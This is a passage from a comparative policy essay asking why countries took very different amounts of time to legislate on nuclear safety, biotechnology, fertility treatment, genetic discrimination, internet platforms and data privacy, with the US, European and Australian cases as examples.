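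France is the exception. It created a state atomic energy commission in 1945 but passed no general statute on nuclear safety and transparency until June 2006, when reactors already supplied nearly four-fifths of its electricity. The state owned the main nuclear organizations, and ministers could regulate them by decree, so neither the government nor the industry had much need for a statute. Ignorance cannot explain the delay, because France had some of the world's best nuclear engineers. Their expertise may even have lengthened it by making the existing arrangement look adequate.

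France passed a law on waste research in 1991, 15 years before its general nuclear safety law. Protests had forced the government to suspend its search for a burial site, and the government needed parliament's help to resume. In Finland, parliament approved a repository by 159 to 3 in 2001, after the municipality of Eurajoki, which already hosted reactors, had agreed to take it. Finnish geologists had studied the rock for years, so the vote reflects both better knowledge of the site and local consent.

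### What comparative studies found

Political scientists have mostly studied why countries built or stopped building reactors, not how long they took to pass nuclear laws, so their work is indirect evidence about delay. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), Herbert Kitschelt compared antinuclear movements with similar aims in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He classified each country by how open its political system was to new demands and how well its government could carry out its policies.

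American opponents of nuclear power could intervene in many ways, including hearings and lawsuits, and the government was too weak to push its program through, so the result was often stalemate. The French system was closed to opponents, and the government was strong enough to keep building reactors. This fits the idea that veto points delay decisions. But Kitschelt had only one country for each of his four combinations of open or closed access and strong or weak government, so he could not separate the effect of institutions from anything else peculiar to each country.

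James Jasper (1990), in *Nuclear Politics*, gave more weight to officials' beliefs. He found that policies in the United States, Sweden and France were fairly similar until the oil crisis of 1973–74. They then diverged, partly depending on whether the officials in charge were enthusiasts for the technology, economists weighing its costs, or people who saw it as a moral question. All three countries had plenty of experts, so Jasper's comparison suggests that more expertise would not have led their governments to the same decision, let alone at the same speed.

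Linda Cohen, Mathew McCubbins and Frances Rosenbluth (1995), in *The Politics of Nuclear Power in Japan and the United States*, argued that American institutions gave opponents more chances to obstruct nuclear power, while Japan's long-governing party could more easily keep its commitments to the industry. Nuclear legislation in the United States also became harder to manage after Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977 and divided its work among several committees. That change may have slowed the waste law in its last years, but it cannot explain the two decades before, when one committee controlled the subject and produced no general law. Even with fewer veto points, Japan did not pass its law on final disposal until 2000, 18 years after Congress passed its own.

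## Why did some countries legislate on biotechnology years before others?

In 1972 and 1973 biologists in California joined DNA from different organisms and copied it in bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Denmark passed a general law on gene technology in 1986 and West Germany did so in 1990, while the United States Congress considered at least a dozen bills in the 1970s and passed none. The timing of laws on fertility treatment and genetic testing varied just as much. Scientists published their methods for anyone to read, so technical complexity cannot explain the differences between countries, just as it could not for railroads or radio.

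### Asilomar and the failed American bills

Some of the biologists planning the early experiments feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. Many of the experiments used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and in 1971 a Stanford laboratory was preparing to give it genes from a virus that causes tumors in hamsters. In February 1975, after a voluntary pause in the research, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed on conditions for resuming it.

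Donald Fredrickson, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned the agreement into detailed guidelines, which he issued on June 23, 1976. They sorted experiments into four levels of containment, from simple laboratories for harmless organisms to sealed ones with airlocks for dangerous germs. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Fredrickson wanted guidelines rather than a law because he could revise them more easily. But the guidelines bound only researchers who took government grants, so a company could legally ignore them.

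Members of Congress tried to close this gap. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017), in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, count 14 bills between the release of the guidelines and the end of 1978. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed the strictest of the well-known ones. It would have created a federal commission to license laboratories, with inspectors and fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile account. Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a paper for the House committee that handled the milder House version, describes that bill as a two-year stopgap that would extend the NIH's safety rules to private work.

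The bills ran into a dispute over preemption, or whether federal law should override state and local law. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had halted some of the research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months. Harvard wanted a federal law that would stop cities from doing this again, while Kennedy defended cities' right to set stricter rules. *Red Tape and DNA*, a June 1978 report by Chira, describes how Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. When an amendment weakened preemption in the House bill, Harvard withdrew its support, and a committee chairman asked Harvard's lobbyist to draft a replacement.

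Historians give two reasons for the bills' failure. The first is lobbying by scientists. Wright, in *Molecular Politics*, treats biomedical research as an industry that regulation would affect, and titles her chapter on these years "Derailing Legislation". Sheldon Krimsky also stresses the scientists' campaign in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, regretted supporting the pause and campaigned against any statute, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Biologists won in New York too, where the governor vetoed a restrictive bill in 1977 after what Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry* (2015) calls "furious lobbying".

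The second reason is that the danger began to look smaller. In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and largely agreed that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not become an epidemic germ. The NIH relaxed its guidelines from January 1979, by which time no experiment with *E. coli* had caused harm. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that many people by then thought the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated.

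These two causes are hard to separate because one contributed to the other. The science journalist Walter Sullivan reported at the time that some of the scientists who had first raised the alarm lobbied against Kennedy's bill because new findings had changed their minds. But the lobbying succeeded before the evidence was complete. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) credited the researchers' campaign when Kennedy abandoned his bill that autumn. In the most direct test of the original fear, government scientists put DNA from a mouse tumor virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The results were mostly reassuring, but they were not published until 1979. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist and critic of the research, complained in 1978 that the NIH was loosening its rules without any program to measure the risk.

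Members of Congress wrote most of their biotechnology bills when they knew least about the danger and lost interest as they learned more, whereas the knowledge-deficit explanation predicts that ignorance would hold them back. The philosopher LeRoy Walters writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that scientists had no firm basis for estimating the harm in 1973 or 1975. Thirty representatives asked for a study of the technology in 1976, but the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, did not publish its report on genetics until April 1981. The report found the early fears mostly unfounded, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics*, though it did not rule out all risk.

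The most likely explanation is that scientists' lobbying stopped the bills in 1977 and 1978, and reassuring evidence then kept them from coming back. The NIH guidelines helped with both by making a statute seem less urgent, much as Herbert Hoover's improvised radio licensing had in the 1920s. Universities were the most important organized interest in these years. Commercial interests were present from the start but still small. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, notes that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, three months before Asilomar, and that Genentech, the first important gene-splicing company, dates from 1976.

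### Why did Denmark and Germany pass laws?

Denmark's law of June 1986 was the first national statute on gene technology. It required approval for factories that used altered organisms and banned releasing them into the environment except with special permission. Danish drug companies were then preparing to use such organisms to make insulin and growth hormone. Denmark also had a minority government that an opposition majority regularly outvoted on environmental questions, which may have helped a strict law pass early.

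West German scientists at first defeated legislation, as their American colleagues had. In *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, Brandt (2025) attributes the failure of a proposed gene-technology law in 1980 to resistance from the Max Planck Society, which runs many of the country's leading institutes, and the German Research Foundation, its main funder of university research. The Green party entered parliament in 1983. A parliamentary commission studied the subject for more than two years and reported in January 1987, but still no statute followed.

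Germany passed a gene technology law soon after its industry needed one. In November 1989 a court in Kassel stopped the chemical company Hoechst from starting up an insulin plant near Frankfurt because parliament had never passed a law allowing gene technology. A statute was in force by July 1, 1990, less than eight months later. Parliament had already had the commission's findings for almost three years when the court ruled, so industry demand for a law, rather than new knowledge, can explain the sudden speed.

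In April 1990 the European Community adopted two directives, which member states must write into their own laws. One covered the use of altered microorganisms in laboratories and factories, and the other the release of altered organisms into the environment. The European Commission wanted common rules partly because different national laws could divide the single market it was trying to complete by the end of 1992. Denmark's early law therefore increased the pressure for a European one.

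The United States, by contrast, regulated biotechnology under statutes that Congress had passed for other purposes. In 1986, the Reagan administration's Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology assigned foods and drugs to the Food and Drug Administration, plants to the Department of Agriculture, and pesticides and some microbes to the Environmental Protection Agency. The framework was based on the view that regulators should assess the product rather than how it was made. Biotechnology companies could work with agencies they already knew, and had little reason to ask for a new law.

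A country can impose binding rules on biotechnology without passing a new statute, as Britain did at first. From 1978, it used its general workplace safety law of 1974 to make researchers report gene-splicing experiments. It also put trade unionists on the committee that advised on these experiments. In 1990, it passed rules specifically for genetically altered organisms as part of a broader environmental statute.

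In *Designs on Nature* (2005), Sheila Jasanoff argued that the United States, Britain and Germany each defined the problem of biotechnology differently. Americans mostly asked whether a given product was safe, while Germans argued about the whole program of state, science and industry behind it. According to Brandt, German critics had been attacking American scientists' talk of cloning and genetically improved humans since the 1960s, because it reminded them of Nazi eugenics. By the 1980s, the German public debate treated gene splicing, embryo research and fertility treatment as one issue, which irritated molecular biologists who thought these had little to do with one another.

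Jasanoff's explanation fits the content of the laws well but their timing less well. German political culture changed much less than the industry's position between 1980, when the scientists won, and 1990, when the law passed.

### Fertility treatment in seven countries

In vitro fertilization (IVF) means fertilizing an egg outside the body and placing the embryo in the womb. The first baby conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in England on July 25, 1978. Clinics in other countries copied the method within a few years. Because these countries faced the same technology at about the same time, comparing when they legislated is close to a controlled comparison.

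| Country | First IVF birth | First general statute | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 1984 | 1988 | 4 |
| Germany | 1982 | 1990 | 8 |
| Britain | 1978 | 1990 | 12 |
| France | 1982 | 1994 | 12 |
| Italy | 1983 | 2004 | 21 |
| Canada | 1983 | 2004 | 21 |
| United States | 1981 | None | More than 40 |

Britain had expert advice as early as July 1984, when a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a licensing authority and a 14-day limit on keeping embryos alive for research. The government could have drafted a bill from these recommendations almost at once. But most members of both houses who spoke in that autumn's debates opposed embryo research on moral grounds, according to *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, a history of the dispute. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 to give initial approval to a private member's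 bill that would have banned the research. The bill's opponents then used up the time available for it.

Doctors and scientists used the delay to organize. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body in 1985, and supporters started a campaign called Progress. In April 1990, days after doctors reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested for inherited disease, the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November and included most of Warnock's scheme.

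Knowledge was part of what changed between 1985 and 1990, because members of Parliament could now see a medical use for the research. But they had understood the proposal well enough in 1984 to reject it, and scientists timed their news and lobbying to change the vote. A law in 1985 would have left supporters of research worse off than having no law.

The United States Congress rarely considered IVF as a separate issue. Spivak and colleagues found 32 bills between 1977 and 1982 that mentioned IVF, but 30 of them were abortion bills. Most would have declared that life begins at conception, which might have outlawed much IVF by accident. Federal rules required an ethics board to approve any federally funded IVF research, and after 1980 the board no longer existed. Opponents of embryo research therefore had the ban they wanted without legislation, while private clinics worked with little federal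 supervision. In 1992 Congress passed a narrow consumer law that required clinics to report their success rates.

In Canada, a royal commission reported in 1993, a government bill died when an election was called in 1997, and Parliament passed a statute in 2004. The Supreme Court struck down many of the statute's provisions in 2010, ruling that they fell under provincial jurisdiction.

### Comparing countries by combinations of causes

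Ordinary statistics are of little use with only seven or ten countries, so Frédéric Varone, Christine Rothmayr and Éric Montpetit used qualitative comparative analysis in *Regulating Biomedicine in Europe and North America* (2006). Researchers using this method describe each country as a combination of conditions that are present or absent, then look for the combinations that go with an outcome.

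Suppose, as an invented example, that the conditions are organized doctors (D), a religious party in government (P) and many veto points (V), with a small letter meaning that the condition is absent. Two countries legislated late. One was DPV and the other was DPv. Since the law came late both with and without many veto points, V made no difference to these two, and the analyst can shorten the result:

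**DPV or DPv = DP**

In this sample, organized doctors together with a religious party would then be enough for a late law. A third late country might be dpV, which would suggest a second, separate route. The method is useful because it can show both routes, which an average across all three countries would hide.

A weakness of comparing countries by combinations of conditions is that there are too few cases. Three yes-or-no conditions allow 8 combinations, but five allow 32, so ten countries would leave at least 22 combinations with no example. Results can also change if the analyst reclassifies the doctors in one borderline country as organized.

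In *Regulating Biomedicine*, Varone, Engeli and Rothmayr Allison compared ten countries on fertility treatment and stem cell research: the seven in the table plus Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland. In this line of research, doctors are a large part of the explanation. Where they organized early and wrote their own rules, they tended to keep more freedom because the government had less reason to step in. Parties and institutions could upset this arrangement. In Switzerland, for instance, a consumer magazine's petition drive led to a 1992 referendum that put limits on fertility treatment into the constitution.

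These studies mainly explain how strict a country's rules are, so they offer only indirect evidence about delay. They do suggest that a profession can postpone a statute without blocking any bill, by regulating itself well enough that few people ask for legislation. The NIH guidelines and the British licensing body both had this effect to some degree.

National character alone does not seem to explain the differences. *The Politics of Biotechnology in North America and Europe*, by Montpetit, Rothmayr and Varone, covers food and farming as well as medicine in nine countries. The United States accepted genetically modified crops with little political dispute but fought for years over stem cells, which suggests that the particular question mattered as much as the country.

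### Religion and morality

Ignorance and economic interest don't explain the arguments over embryos very well, because many of those arguments are moral. A legislator who thinks that destroying an embryo is killing a person will not change position after learning more cell biology, and has no financial stake in the outcome. Churches and anti-abortion campaigns are organized interests too, so interest groups explain part of the opposition. But British party leaders allowed a free vote on embryo research in 1990, and many members followed convictions that did not come from any lobby.

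Human cloning is the clearest case. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and Congress held hearings the following month. Almost nobody in Congress wanted anyone to clone a baby, but some members wanted to ban all cloning of human embryos, while others wanted to let scientists clone embryos for medical research. Each side preferred no law to the other side's law. Spivak and colleagues found seven bills by the end of 1998 that would have banned cloning outright, and none became law. The House passed a ban on all cloning of human embryos in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate never did.

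Britain had already decided that embryo research was acceptable. When a court ruled in November 2001 that the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 did not cover cloned embryos, Parliament took less than three weeks to ban placing one in a womb.

Moral feeling can also bring a law sooner. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of December 1990 made most embryo research a crime. Memories of Nazi medicine had helped people who disagreed about much else to agree broadly that the state should protect embryos from experiments. Religion alone does not predict when a country will legislate. Spain and Italy are both traditionally Catholic, but Spain's Socialist government had the votes for a liberal law in 1988, while Italian coalitions of Catholic and secular parties could not settle the matter until a strict law passed in 2004. An even moral division seems to cause delay when the rules let either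 side stop a bill.

### Who held up the genetic discrimination law?

A genetic test can show that a healthy person is likely to develop a disease, so an insurer might charge that person more or an employer might refuse to hire them. Representative Louise Slaughter of New York, a microbiologist by training, introduced a bill against such discrimination in December 1995. President George W. Bush signed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) more than 12 years later, on May 21, 2008. The vote counts in the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Timeline of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA)* make that delay look puzzling.

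| Chamber and year | For–against |
|---|---|
| Senate, 2003 | 95–0 |
| Senate, 2005 | 98–0 |
| House, 2007 | 420–3 |
| Senate, 2008 | 95–0 |

The U.S. genetic nondiscrimination bill spent most of the years before its passage in House committees. Slaughter (2013), the bill's sponsor, blames a coalition of employers led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for persuading Republican leaders to keep it there, in *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act*. In 1998 she tried to force the bill to the floor with a petition, but could not get the required 218 signatures. In 2003 and 2004 the bill had 242 cosponsors, more than half the House. John Boehner, who chaired one of the committees, held a hearing and did nothing further, and Joe Barton, who chaired another, blocked it. In 2005 Slaughter let a Republican, Judy Biggert of Illinois, introduce the bill. It gained 244 cosponsors and the president's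 support, but still did not get a vote.

Slaughter, a Democrat, sponsored the bill, so her account is not neutral, but other sources agree about the opposition. American Medical News (2005) named the Chamber and the National Association of Manufacturers as powerful opponents, and quoted a Chamber official who called the bill "a law in search of a problem". The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Discrimination*, written as the bill was passing in April 2008, identified the Chamber as the main opponent.

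Democrats won the House in the 2006 election, and the House passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act the next April. Neither the science of genetics nor the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's position had changed much in between, but employers had lost the friendly committee chairs who could stop the bill without a recorded vote. In the Senate, one Republican, Tom Coburn of Oklahoma, then held it up for months. The Nation's *Banning Genetic Discrimination* attributed this mainly to his fear of lawsuits against businesses. He also wanted the bill to protect embryos and fetuses, and he released it after minor changes.

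The unanimous Senate votes are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. Slaughter points out that senators could vote for the bill in 2003 and 2005 knowing the House would stop it, and that the bill took another year of negotiation when it had a real chance of passing in 2008.

Lack of knowledge partly explains the early delay. Slaughter recalls that some members of Congress could not tell genetic testing from cloning or stem cell research, and that she spent years explaining the difference. This might account for the first two or three years, but by the middle of 1998 more than 200 members had signed on to the bill. September 11 delayed it by perhaps two more years, because Congress turned to homeland security.

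Two partly technical questions were still open. One was how to define genetic information, since a family history of cancer reveals something about a person's genes without any test. The other was how much discrimination took place. Slaughter cites cases such as a railroad that secretly tested workers for a supposed tendency to wrist injuries, but opponents replied that such cases were rare. Neither question explains why Congress passed the law when it did. The Congressional Research Service found that few cases had been documented even in 2008, when Congress passed the law, and that the arguments had hardly changed since members introduced the first bills in 1993 or 1994.

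The long negotiation made the bill harder to read. In an essay written before the bill passed, Slaughter called her original proposal "simple, straightforward, non-controversial". Lobbyists for insurers and employers contested every definition, and the text grew each year. Negotiators also dropped life, disability and long-term care insurance from the bill. Much of the bill's policy complexity therefore came from the same opposition that delayed it.

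American states had legislated much sooner. Wisconsin restricted health insurers' use of genetic tests in 1991, and more than 40 states had similar laws by 2008. Austria barred both insurers and employers from using genetic test results in 1994. Canada did not pass a ban until 2017, when members of the governing party voted for it with the opposition, despite objections from the insurance industry and their own cabinet.

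## Why did Congress act fast on some internet questions and not on privacy?

Between 1996 and 1998, when at most about a quarter of American households were online, Congress passed laws on four questions raised by the internet. It has never passed a general law on what companies may do with people's personal data. All five questions concern the same technology, so its complexity alone cannot explain why Congress has taken so much longer on privacy.

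| Question | What raised it | Statute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are platforms liable for what users post? | Court ruling, May 1995 | Section 230, February 1996 | 9 months |
| May websites collect children's data? | Campaign report, March 1996 | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, October 1998 | 2½ years |
| How does copyright apply online? | Government paper, September 1995 | Digital Millennium Copyright Act, October 1998 | 3 years |
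| May states tax internet access? | First bill, March 1997 | Internet Tax Freedom Act, October 1998 | 1½ years |
| May companies collect and sell anyone's data? | Federal Trade Commission report, May 2000 | None | More than 26 years |

The starting events are of different kinds, so small differences among the first four delays mean little.

### Protection for platforms

In May 1995 a New York judge ruled in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's post just as a newspaper could be for what it prints. Prodigy removed offensive posts, and the judge thought this made it an editor. Another court had already protected Prodigy's rival CompuServe, which exercised less control. An online service could therefore reduce its legal risk by leaving everything up.

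Representatives Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill on June 30 to reverse the ruling. Under what became Section 230, a platform is not the legal publisher of what other people post, and it can remove objectionable material in good faith without becoming liable. Kosseff (2023) notes in *What Was the Purpose of Section 230?* that Congress never held a hearing on the proposal and that nobody in the House substantively opposed it. The House voted 420 to 4 in August to add it to a large telecommunications bill, which President Bill Clinton signed the following February.

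Prodigy publicized the Cox-Wyden bill, and a lawyer for its rival America Online had raised the same worry about the ruling. The people who stood to lose were those whom anonymous users would later defame or harass. They were scattered, and most could not yet have known that the law would affect them. Olson expected nobody to organize in that situation.

Congress did not know much about Section 230's effects either. Kosseff shows that negotiators from the two chambers rewrote the text late in the process, adding a sentence that overrode inconsistent state law, and left almost no explanation. In 1997 a federal appeals court read the law as barring most lawsuits over a platform's decision to leave material up.

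The Senate had meanwhile passed a very different measure, by 84 to 16 in June 1995, about three weeks after the Prodigy ruling. Its sponsor, James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, wanted criminal penalties for sending indecent material to minors online. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list the Christian Coalition and other socially conservative groups among his supporters, and librarians, internet providers and software companies among those concerned about the bill. Cox (2020) cites a study finding that 52 percent of the senators who voted for it had no internet connection. Cox was promoting the rival bill, so he had a reason to stress their ignorance, but the Supreme Court did strike down the main indecency provisions in 1997. If ignorance affected the timing of Exon's law at all, it probably made the law pass sooner.

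### Three laws in October 1998

*Web of Deception* (1996), a report by the campaign group Center for Media Education, described how websites marketed to children and collected information from them. The group's successor credits the report with building support for a law. In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, told Congress that most children's sites collected personal data and asked for legislation. The FTC's chairman, Robert Pitofsky, then backed a bill from Senators Richard Bryan and John McCain that would require a parent's consent for children aged 12 and under. The sponsors dropped a separate provision on teenagers after talks with online marketers and civil-liberties groups, and Congress passed the bill within five months of the FTC's request.

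American database companies had resisted privacy laws since the early 1970s, according to O'Reilly's *Children’s Online Privacy Protection Act*. They had less reason to fight the children's privacy law, COPPA, because it covered a small part of their business and few companies wanted to defend collecting data from young children. The law also overrode inconsistent state rules and did not let parents sue. Complaints about cost came after it passed. A trade group told Congress that one children's site had removed its interactive features because compliance would cost $200,000 a year, according to Chief Marketer's *COPPA Compliance Hurts Marketers, Congress Told*.

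Copyright took longer because well-organized industries disagreed. In September 1995 a Clinton administration working group proposed stronger protection for works online, which film studios and record companies wanted. Telephone companies and online services feared they would have to pay for their users' copying, while libraries and electronics makers objected to other parts. The bills stalled in 1996. They moved again after copyright owners accepted limits on online services' liability in return for a requirement that the services take down infringing material when notified. Verizon's *New Coalition Urges Congress*, a press release from the time, lists America Online, the telephone company MCI and the songwriters' society ASCAP on the same side. The Senate passed its version by 99 to 0 in May 1998.

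The Act also banned tools for breaking the digital locks on films, music and software. The ban was at least as technical as anything in a privacy bill, and Congress settled it first. Jessica Litman's history *Digital Copyright* (2001) describes the affected industries largely negotiating the law among themselves, which would explain the three years and the lopsided vote.

Cox and Wyden also introduced the tax bill. Internet companies wanted it, and governors, mayors and county officials opposed it because they feared losing revenue. The opponents could not stop the bill, but they limited its ban on internet access taxes to three years and won an exception for states that already had such taxes. Congress kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

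Three of the four laws passed as parts of larger bills. Section 230 was part of a telecommunications bill that had taken years to negotiate, and the children's and tax laws were both part of a spending bill that passed on October 21, 1998. A general privacy law would be harder to attach to another bill because it would affect almost every business in the country.

### The Federal Trade Commission's request

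The FTC had studied online privacy since 1995. When it asked for a children's privacy law in 1998, it put off recommending a general privacy law to see whether companies would regulate themselves. In a sample of commercial websites at that time, 92 percent collected personal information and only 14 percent disclosed anything about what they did with it.

By early 2000, more sites were posting privacy statements. In *Privacy Online* (2000), the FTC reported that 88 percent of a random sample of 335 sites posted some statement on privacy. The FTC also checked whether the statements promised four things: notice of what a site collected, some choice over its use, access to one's own data, and reasonable security. Only 20 percent of the sites that collected personal information offered all four, even in part. The commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress for a general privacy law.

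From 1998 to 2000, officials did wait to learn more, but mainly about how companies behaved rather than about the technology. The four principles went back to a 1973 government report on computerized records. The FTC also wanted Congress to write them in general terms and leave the details to an agency, so legislators would not have needed to understand web tracking very well.

Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented. In *Prepared Statement on Privacy Online* (2000), he called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and objected that the majority had abandoned self-regulation without good reason. Most members of the Senate Commerce Committee still seemed interested in some kind of law, according to FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation*.

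The FTC dropped the request after the next election. In October 2001 its chairman, Timothy Muris, chosen by President George W. Bush, said that it was too soon for a general privacy law and that the agency would enforce existing laws instead. By then the September 11 attacks had also changed Congress's priorities.

### Failed bills

| Bill | Would it override state laws? | Could people sue? | Outcome |
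|---|---|---|---|
| Online Personal Privacy Act, 2002 | Yes | Yes, over sensitive data | Senate committee approved it; no floor vote |
| Commercial Privacy Bill of Rights, 2011 | Mostly | No | No committee vote |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act, 2022 | Mostly | Yes, with limits | House committee approved it; no floor vote |
| American Privacy Rights Act, 2024 | Mostly | Yes, with limits | House committee canceled its vote |
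| SECURE Data Act, 2026 | Yes | No | Not law by October 2026 |

For most of the period before 2018, large companies preferred no general privacy law, and their opposition explains much of the delay. In June 2018, California passed its privacy law in about a week to head off a stricter ballot initiative. In September 2019, the chief executives of 51 large companies asked Congress for a national law.

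Technology companies wanted a federal privacy law that would replace the states' laws. The Intercept (2019) described industry-funded policy groups promoting a federal law with weak enforcement that would roll back state rules. Facebook, Google, Amazon and Microsoft sponsored one group's annual dinner, and sponsorship required a $35,000 donation.

In September 2003, California banned most unsolicited commercial email, effective January 2004. Marketers and internet providers preferred a single, looser national rule, and in December Congress passed one that overrode most state spam laws before California's ban could take effect. Companies that wanted a similar federal law on privacy faced a California law that was already on the books, and in 2020 the state's voters created an agency to enforce it.

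Preemption is hard to settle because a federal law that overrides state laws can weaken protection in the strictest states. Suppose that, on an invented scale of strictness, California's privacy law scores 7, Virginia's scores 4, and a state without a law scores 0. A federal law that scores 5 and overrides the states would protect people more in Virginia and in the state without a law, but less in California. If it only set a minimum, Californians would lose nothing, but companies would still have to follow California's separate rules and would gain little from supporting it. California has 52 of the 435 House seats, so its members can be a serious obstacle to a law that overrides their state's.

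In 2022, a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 to 2 after both parties had compromised. The bill would have overridden most state privacy laws and let people sue after a two-year wait. Speaker Nancy Pelosi said it did not guarantee the same protections as the law in California, her home state, and she never scheduled a vote. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for privacy, thought its enforcement was too weak. Because Pelosi and Cantwell controlled the agenda, their objections were enough to stop the bill despite its support from both parties on the House committee.

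Cantwell then negotiated the 2024 bill with the Republican who chaired the House committee. This time House Republican leaders objected, partly to private lawsuits, and the committee called off its vote in June. Companies had seen how much such suits could cost them in Illinois, where a 2008 law lets people sue over the use of their fingerprints and faces. Facebook settled one case there for $650 million. Privacy campaigners want companies to face that threat because they doubt that a few regulators can police every company.

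The latest general privacy bill gives business most of what it asked for. The SECURE Data Act, which Representative John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced for House Republicans, would override related state laws and leave enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general. Both parties agree that the bill is friendly to business but disagree about whether that is good, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that Californians could no longer have all data brokers delete their records in one step. Hawaii's consumer protection office also opposed the bill because it would stop the state from passing stronger protections, Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026) reports. The head of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce supported it on behalf of small businesses that struggle with differing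 state rules, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026).

By late October 2026, the United States still had no general federal privacy law. Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), citing a professional association's tracker, counts 49 privacy proposals in the current Congress, two of which have become law. One mainly concerns intimate images shared without consent, and the other limits the sale of mortgage applicants' details.

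The interest-group explanation fits this history only if it includes groups other than industry. Companies could block a federal privacy law before 2018 but have been unable to get one since. States, privacy campaigners and California's representatives now have state privacy laws to defend, so, as with human cloning, both sides often prefer no federal law to the other side's law.

### Twenty-four state laws

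Byte Back (2026) counts 24 states with general privacy laws, up from 20 at the start of the year, with the addition of Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont. Some counts are lower, partly because they leave out Florida, whose law applies mainly to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue (Codamail, *US State Privacy Laws*).

These laws weaken any claim that privacy is too complicated for legislators, since most state legislatures have fewer staff than Congress and meet for only part of the year. But the states may have found the task easier because companies supplied a model. According to a 2021 Reuters investigation, an Amazon lobbyist provided the first draft of Virginia's law. Virginia enacted the law that year, and many states later used a similar framework. Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026) finds that the four newest laws largely follow it too.

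More state privacy laws could make a federal one harder or easier to pass. Each new law gives more members of Congress a local law to protect, but most state laws are mild enough that residents would lose little if a federal law replaced them.

### Why Europe legislated earlier

Colin Bennett's *Regulating Privacy* (1992) compared data protection in Sweden, the United States, West Germany and Britain. Sweden passed its law in 1973, and Congress passed one in 1974 that covered only the federal government's own records. West Germany followed in 1977 and Britain in 1984. Bennett found that the four countries adopted very similar principles but enforced them differently. He attributed the similarity partly to a small international circle of experts who shared ideas.

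Britain's delay is the most informative. Official committees reported on privacy in 1972 and 1978, but the government did not act on either report for years. A 1981 European convention then allowed countries to restrict the flow of data to places without similar protection, and British companies feared losing business. This commercial pressure helped turn the committees' advice into law six years after the second report.

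Abraham Newman's *Protectors of Privacy* (2008) traces Europe's data protection directive to the national agencies that the early laws had created. Some of these agencies could stop companies from sending data abroad. In 1989 the French agency would not let Fiat transfer personnel records to Italy, which had no data protection law, until the company promised in a contract to protect them. Such restrictions threatened the single market that the European Community was trying to complete. The European Commission, which had shown little enthusiasm for a Community-wide law, proposed one in 1990. The directive passed in October 1995 despite industry lobbying.

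In Newman's account, privacy agencies created by earlier laws became an organized interest with a strong bargaining position. The United States had no such agency because Congress had dropped a proposed one from its 1974 law. American states also cannot easily put the same pressure on each other. California's privacy law does not forbid companies to send data to states that lack such a law.

The Commission proposed a stricter replacement, the General Data Protection Regulation, in January 2012. Members of the European Parliament offered nearly 4,000 amendments, and campaigners found that some contained wording copied from company lobbyists. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed that American spies were collecting data from large internet companies. Parliament passed its version by 621 to 10 in March 2014, and the EU adopted the final law in April 2016.

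Nikhil Kalyanpur and Newman, in *The MNC-Coalition Paradox* (2019), argue that American companies depended on European allies, who avoided working with them once the public was paying attention. Agustín Rossi's *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (2018) also treats the Snowden leak as decisive. If they are right, lobbying was slowing and weakening the regulation until lobbying became politically damaging. Europe was also revising an existing law, so inaction would have left companies under the 1995 rules, whereas in the United States it left them without any general federal privacy rules.

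### Australia's age limit

Australia passed a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 in November 2024, eight days after the government introduced it. The public had about a day to comment. Meta, Google, TikTok and X objected, and Meta and Google asked the government to wait for the results of an official trial of age-checking technology. More than 140 academics and other experts had already signed a letter against an age limit.

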